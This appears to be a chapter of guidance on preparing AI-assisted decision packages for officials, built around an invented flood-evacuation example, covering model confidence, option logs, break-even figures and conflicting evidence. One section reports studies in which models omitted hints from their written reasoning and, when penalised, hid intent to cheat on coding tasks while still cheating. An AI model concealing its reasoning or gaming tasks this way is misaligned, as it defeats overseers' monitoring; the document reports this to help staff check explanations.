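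Performance on harder problems was much worse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to state its chance of solving each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%.

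| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated chances were far too high, but they still helped to distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't. A solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, whereas random figures would give 50%. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, and 7.1% of the rest. Solving open problems in mathematics is very different from summarising reports, and the model had picked problems it expected to solve. But the result shows that stated confidence can help to rank answers even when the numbers are badly wrong.

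Staff could use a model's stated confidence to decide which claims in a briefing to check first. They shouldn't use it as a probability in an expected-loss calculation. If a model gives a probability of 60% when the true rate is 10%, a flood official would evacuate on a night when preparing and waiting was the better choice.

A model that declines to answer gives the official a clearer warning than a low percentage does, but leading models differ widely in how often they decline. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 factual questions that don't offer a list of answers to choose from. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the correct answer. The table combines results from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

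| Model | Published | Guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28 October 2026 | 4% |

These percentages show how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. If a model with a rate of 59% didn't know the answers to 40 questions out of 100, it would guess wrongly on about 24 and decline the other 16. A more cautious model may also know less. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, so in 100 questions it would give about ten more right answers and two or three more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or revised some of the questions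 in October, so these rates aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

The rates also don't predict how a model will behave when asked to condense forty reports into two pages for a minister. An agency can test that directly by giving the model past questions whose answers staff now know, including some that the documents don't answer, and recording its stated confidence and how often it declines to answer. If the answers it marked as 90% certain were right only 60% of the time, staff should report that beside the model's figure in the package, or leave the figure out.

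## Setting out the other options and their consequences

An official with a sound estimate of the flood risk still needs to know what else they could do, but the AI system's ranking covers only three options. Staff can add a log of the rejected options and a table showing whom each remaining option would affect, how and when.

### Listing options before scoring them

*The Green Book* (2026), published by Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, sets out how government departments must compare options for proposals that involve significant public spending. Officials write a longlist of anything that might achieve the aim, cut it to about five options, and only then estimate costs and benefits in detail. HM Treasury notes that officials are often tempted to skip the longlist. The temptation is probably greater with an AI system, which needs only seconds to score whatever options it receives.

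The Green Book is for proposals that take months to prepare. A flood team could use a shorter version:

1. State the aim without naming a solution. "Keep people away from the water" allows more options than "evacuate the town".
2. Write down the limits, such as legal powers, time and the capacity of shelters.
3. List options without scoring them, including smaller and larger versions of each.
4. Add doing nothing and waiting, even if nobody favours them.
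5. Remove the options that break a limit, and log the reason.
6. Estimate the consequences of the rest, and only then ask the AI system to rank them.

Doing nothing provides a benchmark for the other options. HM Treasury requires "business as usual" to stay on the shortlist even when it fails to achieve the aim, and points out that people will still act for themselves. Some residents would leave when they saw the river rising, so the loss of 20 for option C should allow for that. If the planners assumed that everyone would stay, the figure is too high and makes evacuation look better than it is.

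Waiting differs from doing nothing because someone prepares and sets a time to decide again. Option B makes sense only if useful information will arrive within six hours and still leave time to clear the area. The package should therefore give the time of the next update and the deadline for acting, for example, "New rain forecast at midnight. Latest safe time to start evacuating: 03:40."

### Logging why each option fell

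A system might not recommend an option because it broke a constraint, was worse than another option on every criterion, scored lower overall, or was never assessed. The log should give the reason for each option that wasn't recommended. In this invented log for the flood, the last column shows what would make each option worth reconsidering.

| Option | Why it fell | Details | What would bring it back |
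|---|---|---|---|
| Divert water onto farmland upstream | Broke a constraint | The official has no power to open the gates | Agreement from the river authority, which has the power |
| Start evacuating at dawn, without preparing | Worse on every count | Loss of 12 if it floods and 1 if not; B is better in both cases | New loss figures |
| B: prepare and decide in six hours | Scored lower | Expected loss of 3.35, against 2.6 for A | A flood chance below 20% |
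| C: do nothing | Scored lower | Expected loss of 6.0 | A flood chance below about 5% |
| Evacuate only the riverside care home | Never assessed | No separate loss figures for the care home | Loss figures for each group |

The dawn evacuation can be dropped whatever the chance of a flood, because B does less harm whether or not a flood comes. B and C were rejected only because of the current probability and loss figures, so they should stay visible in case those figures change. The last column follows the same idea as an ODNI rule that tells American intelligence analysts to identify signs that would make an alternative more or less likely.

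HM Treasury asks for a brief paragraph on each judgement, covering the evidence, assumptions and sources. These paragraphs take little time to write, and without them a reader can't tell a bad option from one that nobody examined.

*Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes a system that searches medical literature and recommends how to handle a patient's case. Across 150 test cases, it started with an average of 576 papers, kept 53, drew seven main claims from them and gave the doctor three recommendations. It selects claims by relevance, quality of method and support in the literature, and drops a claim if another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one.

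That last step has a clear justification, but an earlier one is harder to defend. The system gives a very low relevance score to any paper whose abstract has fewer than 150 characters, because there is too little text to judge. It can then drop the paper for its low score without having really assessed its relevance. A log for a system like this should show how many papers were dropped at each step, and should separate those with too little text from those judged not relevant.

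### How much the law expects

Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because developers often settle on a project before they have seriously studied the alternatives. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 7 November 2018*, usually called *Holohan*, concerned a ring road in Kilkenny, Ireland. The county council had considered a bridge across the whole floodplain but dropped it early for a cheaper option, and its environmental statement did not discuss the bridge in detail.

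The court ruled that a developer must outline the main alternatives it studied, including their environmental effects, and give reasons for its choice. This applied no matter how early the developer had rejected an alternative or who had suggested it. But the alternatives did not need as full an assessment as the chosen project. The court was applying an older version of the directive on environmental impact assessment. *Annex IV* (2014) now also requires a comparison of the alternatives' environmental effects.

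An English Administrative Court judge had gone further in *Heard v Broadland DC* (2012). Three councils planned major housing growth north-east of Norwich, and a resident who led a campaign against it took them to court. The judge found that the councils had not properly explained why they preferred that area to the alternatives. He said an assessment is meant partly to test whether the option preferred at the start should still be preferred at the end. The more obvious way to do that, he said, was to examine the reasonable alternatives equally, though the law did not expressly require it.

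The judge also accepted that councils need not re-examine an option at every stage, as long as the original reasons for rejecting it are still sound. Readers must be able to find those reasons without a "paper chase" through earlier documents.

The two rulings applied different laws, one for single projects and one for long-term plans, and neither law is designed for an emergency evacuation. The rulings still suggest a sensible approach, which is that staff should examine any option that could plausibly rank first as carefully as the favourite, and give the others a line in the log.

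In the US, Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) also requires federal agencies to study a reasonable range of alternatives to major actions, including not acting, and any environmental harm that not acting would cause. Agencies don't have to choose the least harmful option, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality finished removing its regulations under the Act in January 2026, but the Act itself still requires agencies to study alternatives.

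### Consequences by option, group and time

HM Treasury recommends a summary table with a row for each shortlisted option. The table shows the main figures, the cost to the public finances, who gains or loses, and effects that can't be expressed in money. It is meant to stop readers from judging options only by their ratio of benefits to costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) had found that decision-makers still overemphasised that ratio.

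In the flood example, emergency planners could have broken down their January loss figures by affected group. In this invented breakdown, the losses for each option add up to the example's totals.

| Option | Group | Tonight | Later | Loss if it floods | Loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Care home residents | Frail people travel in the dark | Some become ill after the move | 1.2 | 1.0 |
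| A | Other residents | Families leave home | Repairs if it floods | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| A | Crews and businesses | Crews clear the streets | Lost stock or trade | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| B | Care home residents | Staff pack and wait | A rushed move if the water rises | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| B | Other residents | Families pack and wait | Some leave too late | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| B | Crews and businesses | Crews stand by | Rescues and lost stock if it floods | 2.0 | 0.3 |
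| C | Care home residents | No action | Deaths and injuries if it floods | 9.0 | 0 |
| C | Other residents | No action | Deaths and damaged homes if it floods | 8.0 | 0 |
| C | Crews and businesses | No action | Dangerous rescues if it floods | 3.0 | 0 |

Half of the harm from a needless evacuation falls on the care home, and the official could not have seen this from the total of 2.

The breakdown would also have let staff make a rough estimate for the option that nobody assessed, which is to move the care home residents now while everyone else prepares and waits. At a 30% chance of a flood, the expected loss from this partial evacuation is 1.06 for the care home, 1.27 for other residents and 0.81 for crews and businesses, or 3.14 in total. That is worse than A at 2.6 but better than B at 3.35. The true figure could be lower, since it is easier to move the care home residents on empty roads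 than along with the rest of the town, but it would have to fall by more than 0.54 to beat A.

### Finding the break-even probabilities

The break-even probability for two options is the chance of a flood at which their expected losses are equal. If the chance is p, A and B break even when:

4p + 2(1 − p) = 10p + 0.5(1 − p)

This simplifies to 2 + 2p = 0.5 + 9.5p, so 7.5p = 1.5 and p = 0.20.

A quicker way to get the same break-even point is to divide the extra harm the more cautious option does if there is no flood by the sum of that extra harm and the harm it avoids if there is one. Compared with B, evacuating does 1.5 units more harm if there is no flood and avoids 6 units if there is one, so the break-even point is 1.5 ÷ 7.5, or 20%. Compared with C, B does 0.5 units more harm if there is no flood and avoids 10 units if there is one, so the break-even point is 0.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 4.8%.

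| Chance of a serious flood | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | C: do nothing |
| From about 5% to 20% | B: prepare and decide in six hours |
| Above 20% | A: evacuate now |

When the forecast changes, an official can use this table without redoing the arithmetic. But tonight's plausible range of 15–45% overlaps the rows for both B and A.

HM Treasury uses the term "switching value" for the point at which a change in any assumption would make another option better. It asks officials to calculate switching values for at least the preferred option. They can do this for judgements about harm as well as for probabilities.

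### The value judgement inside a recommendation

Suppose the official thinks the planners underestimated the harm of a needless evacuation, and raises it from 2 to 3. Evacuating now would then do 2.5 units more harm than B on a dry night, so the break-even point becomes 2.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 29%. The forecast is still 30%, but evacuating now is only slightly better than B, when before it was clearly better.

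| Change to the loss figures | A beats B above | Better option at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | A, by 0.75 |
| A needless evacuation does 3 units of harm instead of 2 | 29% | A, by 0.05 |
| Moving people does 1 more unit of harm, flood or no flood | 33% | B, by 0.25 |
| Harm to care home residents counts double | 21% | A, by 0.96 |

The second and third rows show why staff must define each harm carefully. If a needless evacuation is worse because people will ignore the next warning, the extra harm arises only when no flood comes. But if it is worse because the journey is dangerous for frail people, the extra harm arises in a flood too, so A would lose 5 in a flood and 3 otherwise, and the recommendation would change to B.

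Some value judgements matter much less. People could argue at length about whether harm to care home residents should count double, but with these figures, doubling it moves the break-even point by only about one percentage point. Staff can use this kind of test to decide which judgements to show the official.

Every recommendation to act includes a judgement of this kind, even if nobody wrote it down. If a language model recommends evacuation without giving any loss figures, staff can calculate how harmful a needless evacuation could be before the recommendation stopped making sense. With the other figures unchanged and a 30% chance of a flood, A is better than B only if a needless evacuation does less than about 3.1 units of harm. The official can then say whether that limit seems right.

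The people who built the AI system have no authority to make this judgement. The emergency planners who wrote the loss figures know more about evacuations, but they would also have to run one, which gives them an interest in the answer. HM Treasury has analysts estimate the effects and leaves those with authority to decide how to balance them.

HM Treasury's method for weighting gains to poorer households shows how analysts can keep a value judgement visible. To weight a group's gains, they divide the national median income by the group's median income, both adjusted for household size, and raise the result to the power of 1.3. An extra £1,000 for a group with half the national median income then counts as about £2,460. Analysts must show the results with and without the weights, so a decision-maker who disagrees with the weights can see how much difference they make.

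For floods, an elected council could debate and approve the loss figures before the season starts. The public could object in advance, and the official would not have to put a value on harm for the first time at 21:40. But a council can't foresee every situation, such as an outbreak of flu in the care home, so the official needs to be free to depart from its figures and record why. The official can't rely on national standard values instead. HM Treasury tells analysts to value small changes in the risk of death using a standard figure published by the Department for Transport, but says the figure is not for emergencies or rescues.

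HM Treasury advises against simple "weighting and scoring", in which people give each effect a number and add the numbers up, because the weights lack an objective basis and can make decisions less transparent. The flood example's "common units of harm" are also open to this criticism. Break-even figures show how wrong the units would have to be before the choice changed, though they don't make the units objective.

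### Showing the spread of outcomes

Experienced commanders often recognise a familiar type of emergency and act with little deliberation. Comfort (2013) explains that this can fail when events are unfamiliar or complex. Someone may then understand the situation well without knowing what the options are or what each would lead to. Researchers use the term "option awareness" for knowing how the options compare and why.

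*Sympathetic Decisions* (Drury, Klein and colleagues, 2013) describes displays designed to show the options and their consequences. A computer model runs each option through up to thousands of "what if" cases, such as the wind rising or a fire engine breaking down. The display shows the cost of each case as a dot above the option, so a manager can compare the best, worst and typical results. In their example, three options have the same average cost. A manager who fears a disaster might choose the option with the mildest worst case. Another manager might prefer a different option because they know how to prevent its worst case.

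The displays can also show harm to people outside the immediate emergency. In one case, a manager needed eleven fire engines from neighbouring areas and had four ways to get them. All four had the same arrival times, so a ranking by arrival time alone would not have shown that some would leave the neighbouring areas much less able to fight their own fires than others.

Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013) summarises the main research on these displays, by Pfaff, Klein and colleagues. In simulated emergencies, people with a display decided faster, more accurately and more confidently than people without one. The gain in accuracy matters most, because confidence is useful only when it is justified.

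This evidence is encouraging, but the designers of the displays ran the tests themselves and compared the displays with having no display. The tests don't show whether a spread of outcomes works better than a short table with a recommendation. The displays are also limited to what the underlying model simulates, so if it never simulates the exit road closing, no dot will show the consequences of a closure.

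Counts may be easier to understand than percentages. Drury and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which physicians correctly worked out what a positive test result meant more than four times as often when they saw counts of patients rather than probabilities. For the flood, staff could write: "Out of 100 nights like this, expect a serious flood on 30. Evacuating causes 4 units of harm on those nights and 2 on the other 70. Doing nothing causes 20 on those nights and none on the other 70."

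### How a comparison can mislead

A table of options can be entirely accurate and still steer the official towards one of them, most simply by surrounding it with weak alternatives. HM Treasury asks for shortlists that offer genuine choices and include a "do minimum" option that only just achieves the aim. If the favoured option costs much more than the minimum, the official can ask what the extra money would buy.

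Weak options can influence people's choices even when nobody would choose them. In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto reported that more people picked one of two options when a third was added that was clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the other. The dawn evacuation belongs in the log because it is worse than B on every count, and putting it in the main table could make B more attractive for no good reason.

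The wording of consequences can also affect which option people choose. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 people would die under that programme, which means the same thing, only 22% did.

An official could read that evacuation "avoids 16 of the 20 units of harm from a flood" or that it "does harm whether or not a flood comes", and both are true. HM Treasury prefers totals for each option rather than differences from business as usual, and the loss table does the same. A package that describes the options in words should frame them all the same way.

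Effects that are hard to count are often left out. HM Treasury tells analysts to express effects in money if they can, in other numbers if they can't, and in words if neither is possible. Suppose the planners left out the chance that people will ignore the next flood warning after a false alarm. Staff may be unable to measure that effect, but they can work out how large it would have to be to make B as good as A. At a 30% chance of a flood, it would have to add about 1.07 units to the harm of a needless evacuation. The official can then consider whether lost trust could be as bad as half of all the other harm from a needless evacuation.

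### A model's own account of what it rejected

If nobody kept a log, an inquiry could ask the AI system why it rejected the other options. How reliable the answer is depends on the system. One that calculates expected losses can repeat the calculation exactly, provided staff saved its data and settings. A language model writes a new answer, which can include sensible reasons for rejecting a partial evacuation even if that option played no part in its original answer.

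Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and saving that text is better than asking for reasons later. But the text can still leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

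Training can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Baker and colleagues advise developers against putting strong pressure on written reasoning, and Google cited its own case to show why it does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

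Tidy reasoning is weak evidence of a sound process. If a supplier has trained a model to write reasons that reviewers like, the reasons may improve while the decisions stay the same. Agencies would benefit from asking suppliers whether they have done this.

Staff can test a stated reason by changing the facts. If the model's stated reason for rejecting B is that the exit road might close, they can add to the request that the road will certainly stay open, then run it several times, since the answers may vary. If the model still rejects B just as often, the road probably wasn't the main reason.

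A log made at the time avoids much of the problem because it doesn't depend on the model's explanation. Staff write the list of options, ordinary software saves the scores and the times, and a person enters the reason for each rejection. People also invent reasons after the event, so they should make each entry before the official decides and before anyone knows whether the river flooded. An inquiry could then check the log's figures against the saved data. If nobody assessed the partial evacuation, the log would show that, whatever explanation the model produced later.

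## Reporting evidence that conflicts

Investigators who read the log of rejected options will also want to know who disagreed with the recommendation and whether the official heard about the disagreement. Staff can easily miss some disagreements unless they look for them.

### Where conflicts arise

The flood details in this table are invented.

| Conflict | In the flood example | How to find it |
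|---|---|---|
| Between sources | The town gauge reads high, but a resident says the river looks normal | Compare what each source reports about the same place and time |
| Between models | One model puts the chance of a serious flood at 30% and another at 12% | Run a second model, preferably from a different developer |
| Between repeated runs of one model | A language model recommends evacuation in seven runs out of ten | Send the same request several times and count the answers |
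| Between the AI and a human expert | The river engineer would wait | Ask the expert before showing them the AI's answer |
| Within one explanation | The text says the river is falling, then recommends evacuation because it is rising | Compare each reason with the others and with the conclusion |

Summaries can hide conflicts between sources. Bâra and Oprea criticise AI systems that summarise medical research for this, and built their own system to report contradictory findings. Someone who uses a language model to condense forty reports could separately ask it which ones disagree, then read those.

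If a model's answer changes from run to run, the official should know. Ten identical answers add little support beyond the first, because they come from the same model and data. Contradictions within an explanation are also worth pointing out, because participants in the study by Kim and colleagues accepted most wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself.

Experts should give their views before they see the AI's answer, because it may change their minds. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool for finding broken bones in X-rays. When radiologists used it, their agreement with one another rose from 0.52 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The tool may have corrected some mistakes, but experts who have all seen its answer no longer give fully independent opinions.

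### Who turns out to be right

The fracture study also examined 86 cases in which five or more radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76. By contrast, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a screening study in Singapore, found that when the AI and a reader disagreed, the AI was right 55% of the time against consultants, 63% against senior residents and 67% against junior residents.

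The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first compared the AI with a majority of radiologists, while the second used individual readers. Together they show that neither always trusting the expert nor always trusting the AI is safe. The most useful record shows whether the experts or the AI were right in past disagreements, since a system can be accurate overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where experts object. An agency that has no such record should say so in the package.

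### Reporting a conflict in four steps

Staff can report any of these conflicts in the same way:

1. State the disagreement in a sentence or two, with each side's conclusion and main reason.
2. Check whether the parties share data, methods or a model. If they do, they could both be wrong for the same reason.
3. Say what would settle the disagreement, and by when.
4. Say whether it changes the choice.

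Suppose the river authority runs a second flood model, which puts the chance of a serious flood at 12%. Given the loss figures in the example, the two models lead to different decisions.

| Estimate | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B | Expected loss of C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model: 30% | 2.60 | 3.35 | 6.00 | A, by 0.75 |
| Second model: 12% | 2.24 | 1.64 | 2.40 | B, by 0.60 |
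| Average: 21% | 2.42 | 2.50 | 4.20 | A, by less than 0.1 |

Preparing and waiting (B) would add 0.75 units of expected harm if the first model is right, and evacuating now (A) would add 0.60 if the second is. An official who saw only the average would think the choice hardly mattered, because on average the two options are almost equally good. The average also doesn't show how much the official could gain by finding out which model to believe. If each is equally likely to be right, an official who knew which one was right would face an average loss of 2.12 (the midpoint of 1.64 and 2.60), which is 0.30 less than the loss from evacuating now on the 21% estimate.

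The average is still a reasonable basis for a decision if there is no time to learn more and no reason to prefer either model. But it gives the two models equal weight. If the official gives the second model more than about 56% of the weight, the combined estimate falls below 20% and B becomes the better option.

Both models use the 18:00 rain forecast, so their results are not fully independent. Because the upstream gauge is broken, the first model estimates the current river level, while the second assumes the river hasn't risen since the last reading at 17:40. Someone could check the level by hand in 40 minutes.

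That reading might not close the whole gap between the estimates. When staff reran the first system with the lowest plausible inputs, its estimate fell only to 15%, so at least some of the gap probably comes from the models themselves. The reading could therefore be worth at most 0.30 units.

The note in the package could read: "Two models give different estimates. Evacuating now is better if the first model's 30% is right, but preparing and waiting is better if the second model's 12% is right. Both rely on the 18:00 rain forecast, but the second assumes that the river upstream has not risen since 17:40. A manual reading could test this by 22:00. If you have to decide now, evacuating is very slightly better at the average of 21%."

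### How second opinions affect decisions

Reporting a conflict can also make decisions worse. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI system's answers, which were right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Some people also saw a second opinion or could ask for one.

The table compares them with people who saw only the AI's answer. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

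| Experiment | Second opinion | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (428 people) | Always shown | Fell (*d* = 0.26 to 0.44) | Rose (*d* = 0.14 to 0.22) | No significant change |
| 2 (516 people) | Always shown, and described as coming from a person or another AI | Fell in three of four groups | Rose in all four groups | Fell in two of four groups |
| 3 (336 people) | Shown on request | No significant change | Rose (*d* = 0.12 to 0.16) | No significant change |

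In the first experiment, the second opinions came from people who agreed with the AI often, about half the time or rarely. Even the opinions that usually agreed with the AI reduced over-reliance by about 12 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 6. The increase in under-reliance affected accuracy more because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, which created many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. If the same effects held elsewhere, these second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time.

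In the second experiment, a dissent attributed to "another AI model" had much the same effect as one attributed to a person, and the difference was not significant. All the second opinions actually came from people, though, and a real second model might make different mistakes.

In the third experiment, only about a third of those who could request a second opinion did. Lu and colleagues matched 31 people who had requested one with similar people who had seen only the AI's answers. The second opinions in this comparison came from people who usually agreed with the AI. Over-reliance was 47% among those who had asked and 61% among the others (*d* of about 0.28), with no significant rise in under-reliance. Those who had asked were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the second opinions usually disagreed with the AI, under-reliance rose among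 those who asked for them.

The result for requested opinions is promising but weak. It comes from an exploratory analysis of a few people who chose to ask, and these people may have differed from their matches in ways the survey didn't measure. They were only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong.

Film reviews are very different from evacuations, and the participants worked very quickly. In the first experiment, the median person finished in 176 seconds, less than nine seconds for each review of 280 to 300 words. Many people probably skimmed the reviews and used disagreement as a quick sign that the AI was unreliable. An official with time to study the reasons for a dissent might use it better.

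### What people do when they see a disagreement

Newer experiments suggest that showing people a disagreement isn't enough to help them use it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. A language model gave three answers for each car, one based on its photographs, one on its specifications and one on both together. Some participants saw only the combined answer, while others saw all three. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined answer was right 75% of the time, whether or not the other two agreed.

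| | Combined advice only | All three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and specifications agreed: accepted correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Photographs and specifications agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Photographs and specifications conflicted: accepted correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Photographs and specifications conflicted: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the answers agree made people more willing to accept the advice, even when it was wrong, while seeing them conflict had almost no effect. Participants hadn't been told what a conflict meant, and in this experiment the advice was no more likely to be wrong when the answers conflicted. But trusting the advice more when the answers agreed was a mistake, because the answers came from one model and agreement didn't make the advice more accurate. A package that reports agreement should therefore indicate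 whether the parties reached their conclusions independently.

The number of opinions matters too. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. The 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Participants made better decisions with three advisers than with one on the income and dating tasks, but five produced no further gain.

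When all five advisers agreed on whether a defendant would reoffend, participants who had first disagreed with them switched 67% of the time. This fell to 38% when one adviser dissented and 21% when the panel split three to two. After a four-to-one split, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones in all three tasks, but after a three-to-two split they were not significantly more accurate in any. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, though a nearly even split also gives people less to learn from. A short explanation of why the advisers disagree would probably be more useful to an official than five separate opinions.

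A language model can also write the case for each side. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar science and technology. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Those who questioned a single AI that argued for one answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

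The people who read debates began with less than 50% accuracy, so some of the gain could have come from giving up a mistaken belief and guessing. Even so, hearing both sides seems better than hearing one persuasive adviser, but it doesn't replace checking the facts, since more than four in ten still chose the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of debates about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time.

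None of these experiments used officials making real decisions. They are good evidence that a dissent can influence people for poor reasons, but they can't show how a flood official would respond to the note about the two models.

### The competing-hypotheses matrix

Sometimes the conflict is about what the evidence means. Intelligence analysts have a method for this, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. His account, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, recommends it for controversial questions because it leaves a record of what analysts considered.

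Analysts draw a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. They rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They then add up only the negative ratings for each explanation, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

This invented matrix compares two reasons the upstream gauge might have stopped working. If flood water damaged the gauge, the river may be higher than the AI system estimated.

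| Evidence | Flood water damaged it | It lost power |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain fell in the valley that afternoon | 2 | 0 |
| A farmer saw fast water near the gauge at 17:30 | 2 | 0 |
| The gauge failed in the same way during the last flood | 2 | 0 |
| The last reading, at 17:40, was normal | −2 | 0 |
| Nearby houses still had power at 18:00 | 0 | −1 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

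The power failure ranks first, although nothing in the table supports it and three pieces of evidence support flood damage. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) criticises the method for ignoring supporting evidence in this way. The rule makes sense for a claim such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. But a single normal reading doesn't rule out flood damage, because the water could have risen very quickly or the reading could have been wrong.

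Mandel and colleagues tested the method with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half received training and used the matrix, while the others worked however they liked. Both groups had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues. The analysts who used the method were better at recognising which clues were useful, but the others judged the probabilities slightly more accurately.

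*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the analysts in the trial had worked. It found that 80% of the untrained group had drawn up a similar table of their own, and that most of the trained group had not followed the rule of counting only negative evidence. The trial therefore gives little reason to train people in the full method, but it doesn't show that laying out evidence in a table is a bad idea.

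*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes a larger experiment that used vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts normally receive. The researchers asked 227 Canadian graduates whether graffiti was the work of gang members or street artists. The method didn't make the participants' probabilities more consistent. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy because the cases had no correct answers.

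Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which people using the matrix treated two clues as separate evidence even though one always matched the other. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. The same mistake could easily happen with reports that share an origin, so staff should combine such reports into one row.

The matrix is most useful as a display of which facts fit each explanation. A missing column can also show an official that nobody considered another possibility, as happened with Iraq's weapons. Staff shouldn't use the matrix's total to choose between explanations. They can instead ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true, and how common each cause is.

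Combining several analysts' judgements may be a simpler way to improve accuracy. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them, the mean error fell by 61%. Even if the package reports an average, it still needs to show any disagreement that affects the choice.

### When a conflict is too small to report

An official can't read about every disagreement, so staff can start by calculating how much weight a dissenting estimate would need to change the choice. For the flood, the first model's estimate is 30% and the break-even point is 20%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The weight needed is therefore 10 ÷ (30 − dissenting estimate).

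| Dissenting estimate | Weight it needs before B is better than A |
|---|---|
| 25% | No weight is enough |
| 18% | More than 83% |
| 12% | More than 56% |
| 2% | More than 36% |

The 25% estimate can stay in the log because it leads to the same choice. The river authority's 12% estimate belongs beside the recommendation, since an official could reasonably trust that model more than the first. A resident's guess of 2% would change the choice with less weight than the 12% estimate needs, but it probably doesn't deserve even that much. Staff therefore have to consider the evidence and track record behind a conflicting estimate, as well as how far it is from the main one.

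Some conflicts are worth reporting whatever the calculation shows. If the resident says the road out of town is under water, someone should check, because the claim is specific and could make evacuation dangerous. Small objections can also add up. If three separate faults in the model each mean the estimate should be four percentage points lower, none changes the choice alone, but together they lower the estimate from 30% to 18%, which makes B the better choice.

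Weak conflicting evidence can do harm if it looks as important as the main evidence. In the film-review experiments, people relied less on the AI when a second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. Lu and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by supplying bad second opinions to undermine a reliable system. For example, a business that would lose money in an evacuation might commission a forecast to cast doubt on the system's recommendation.

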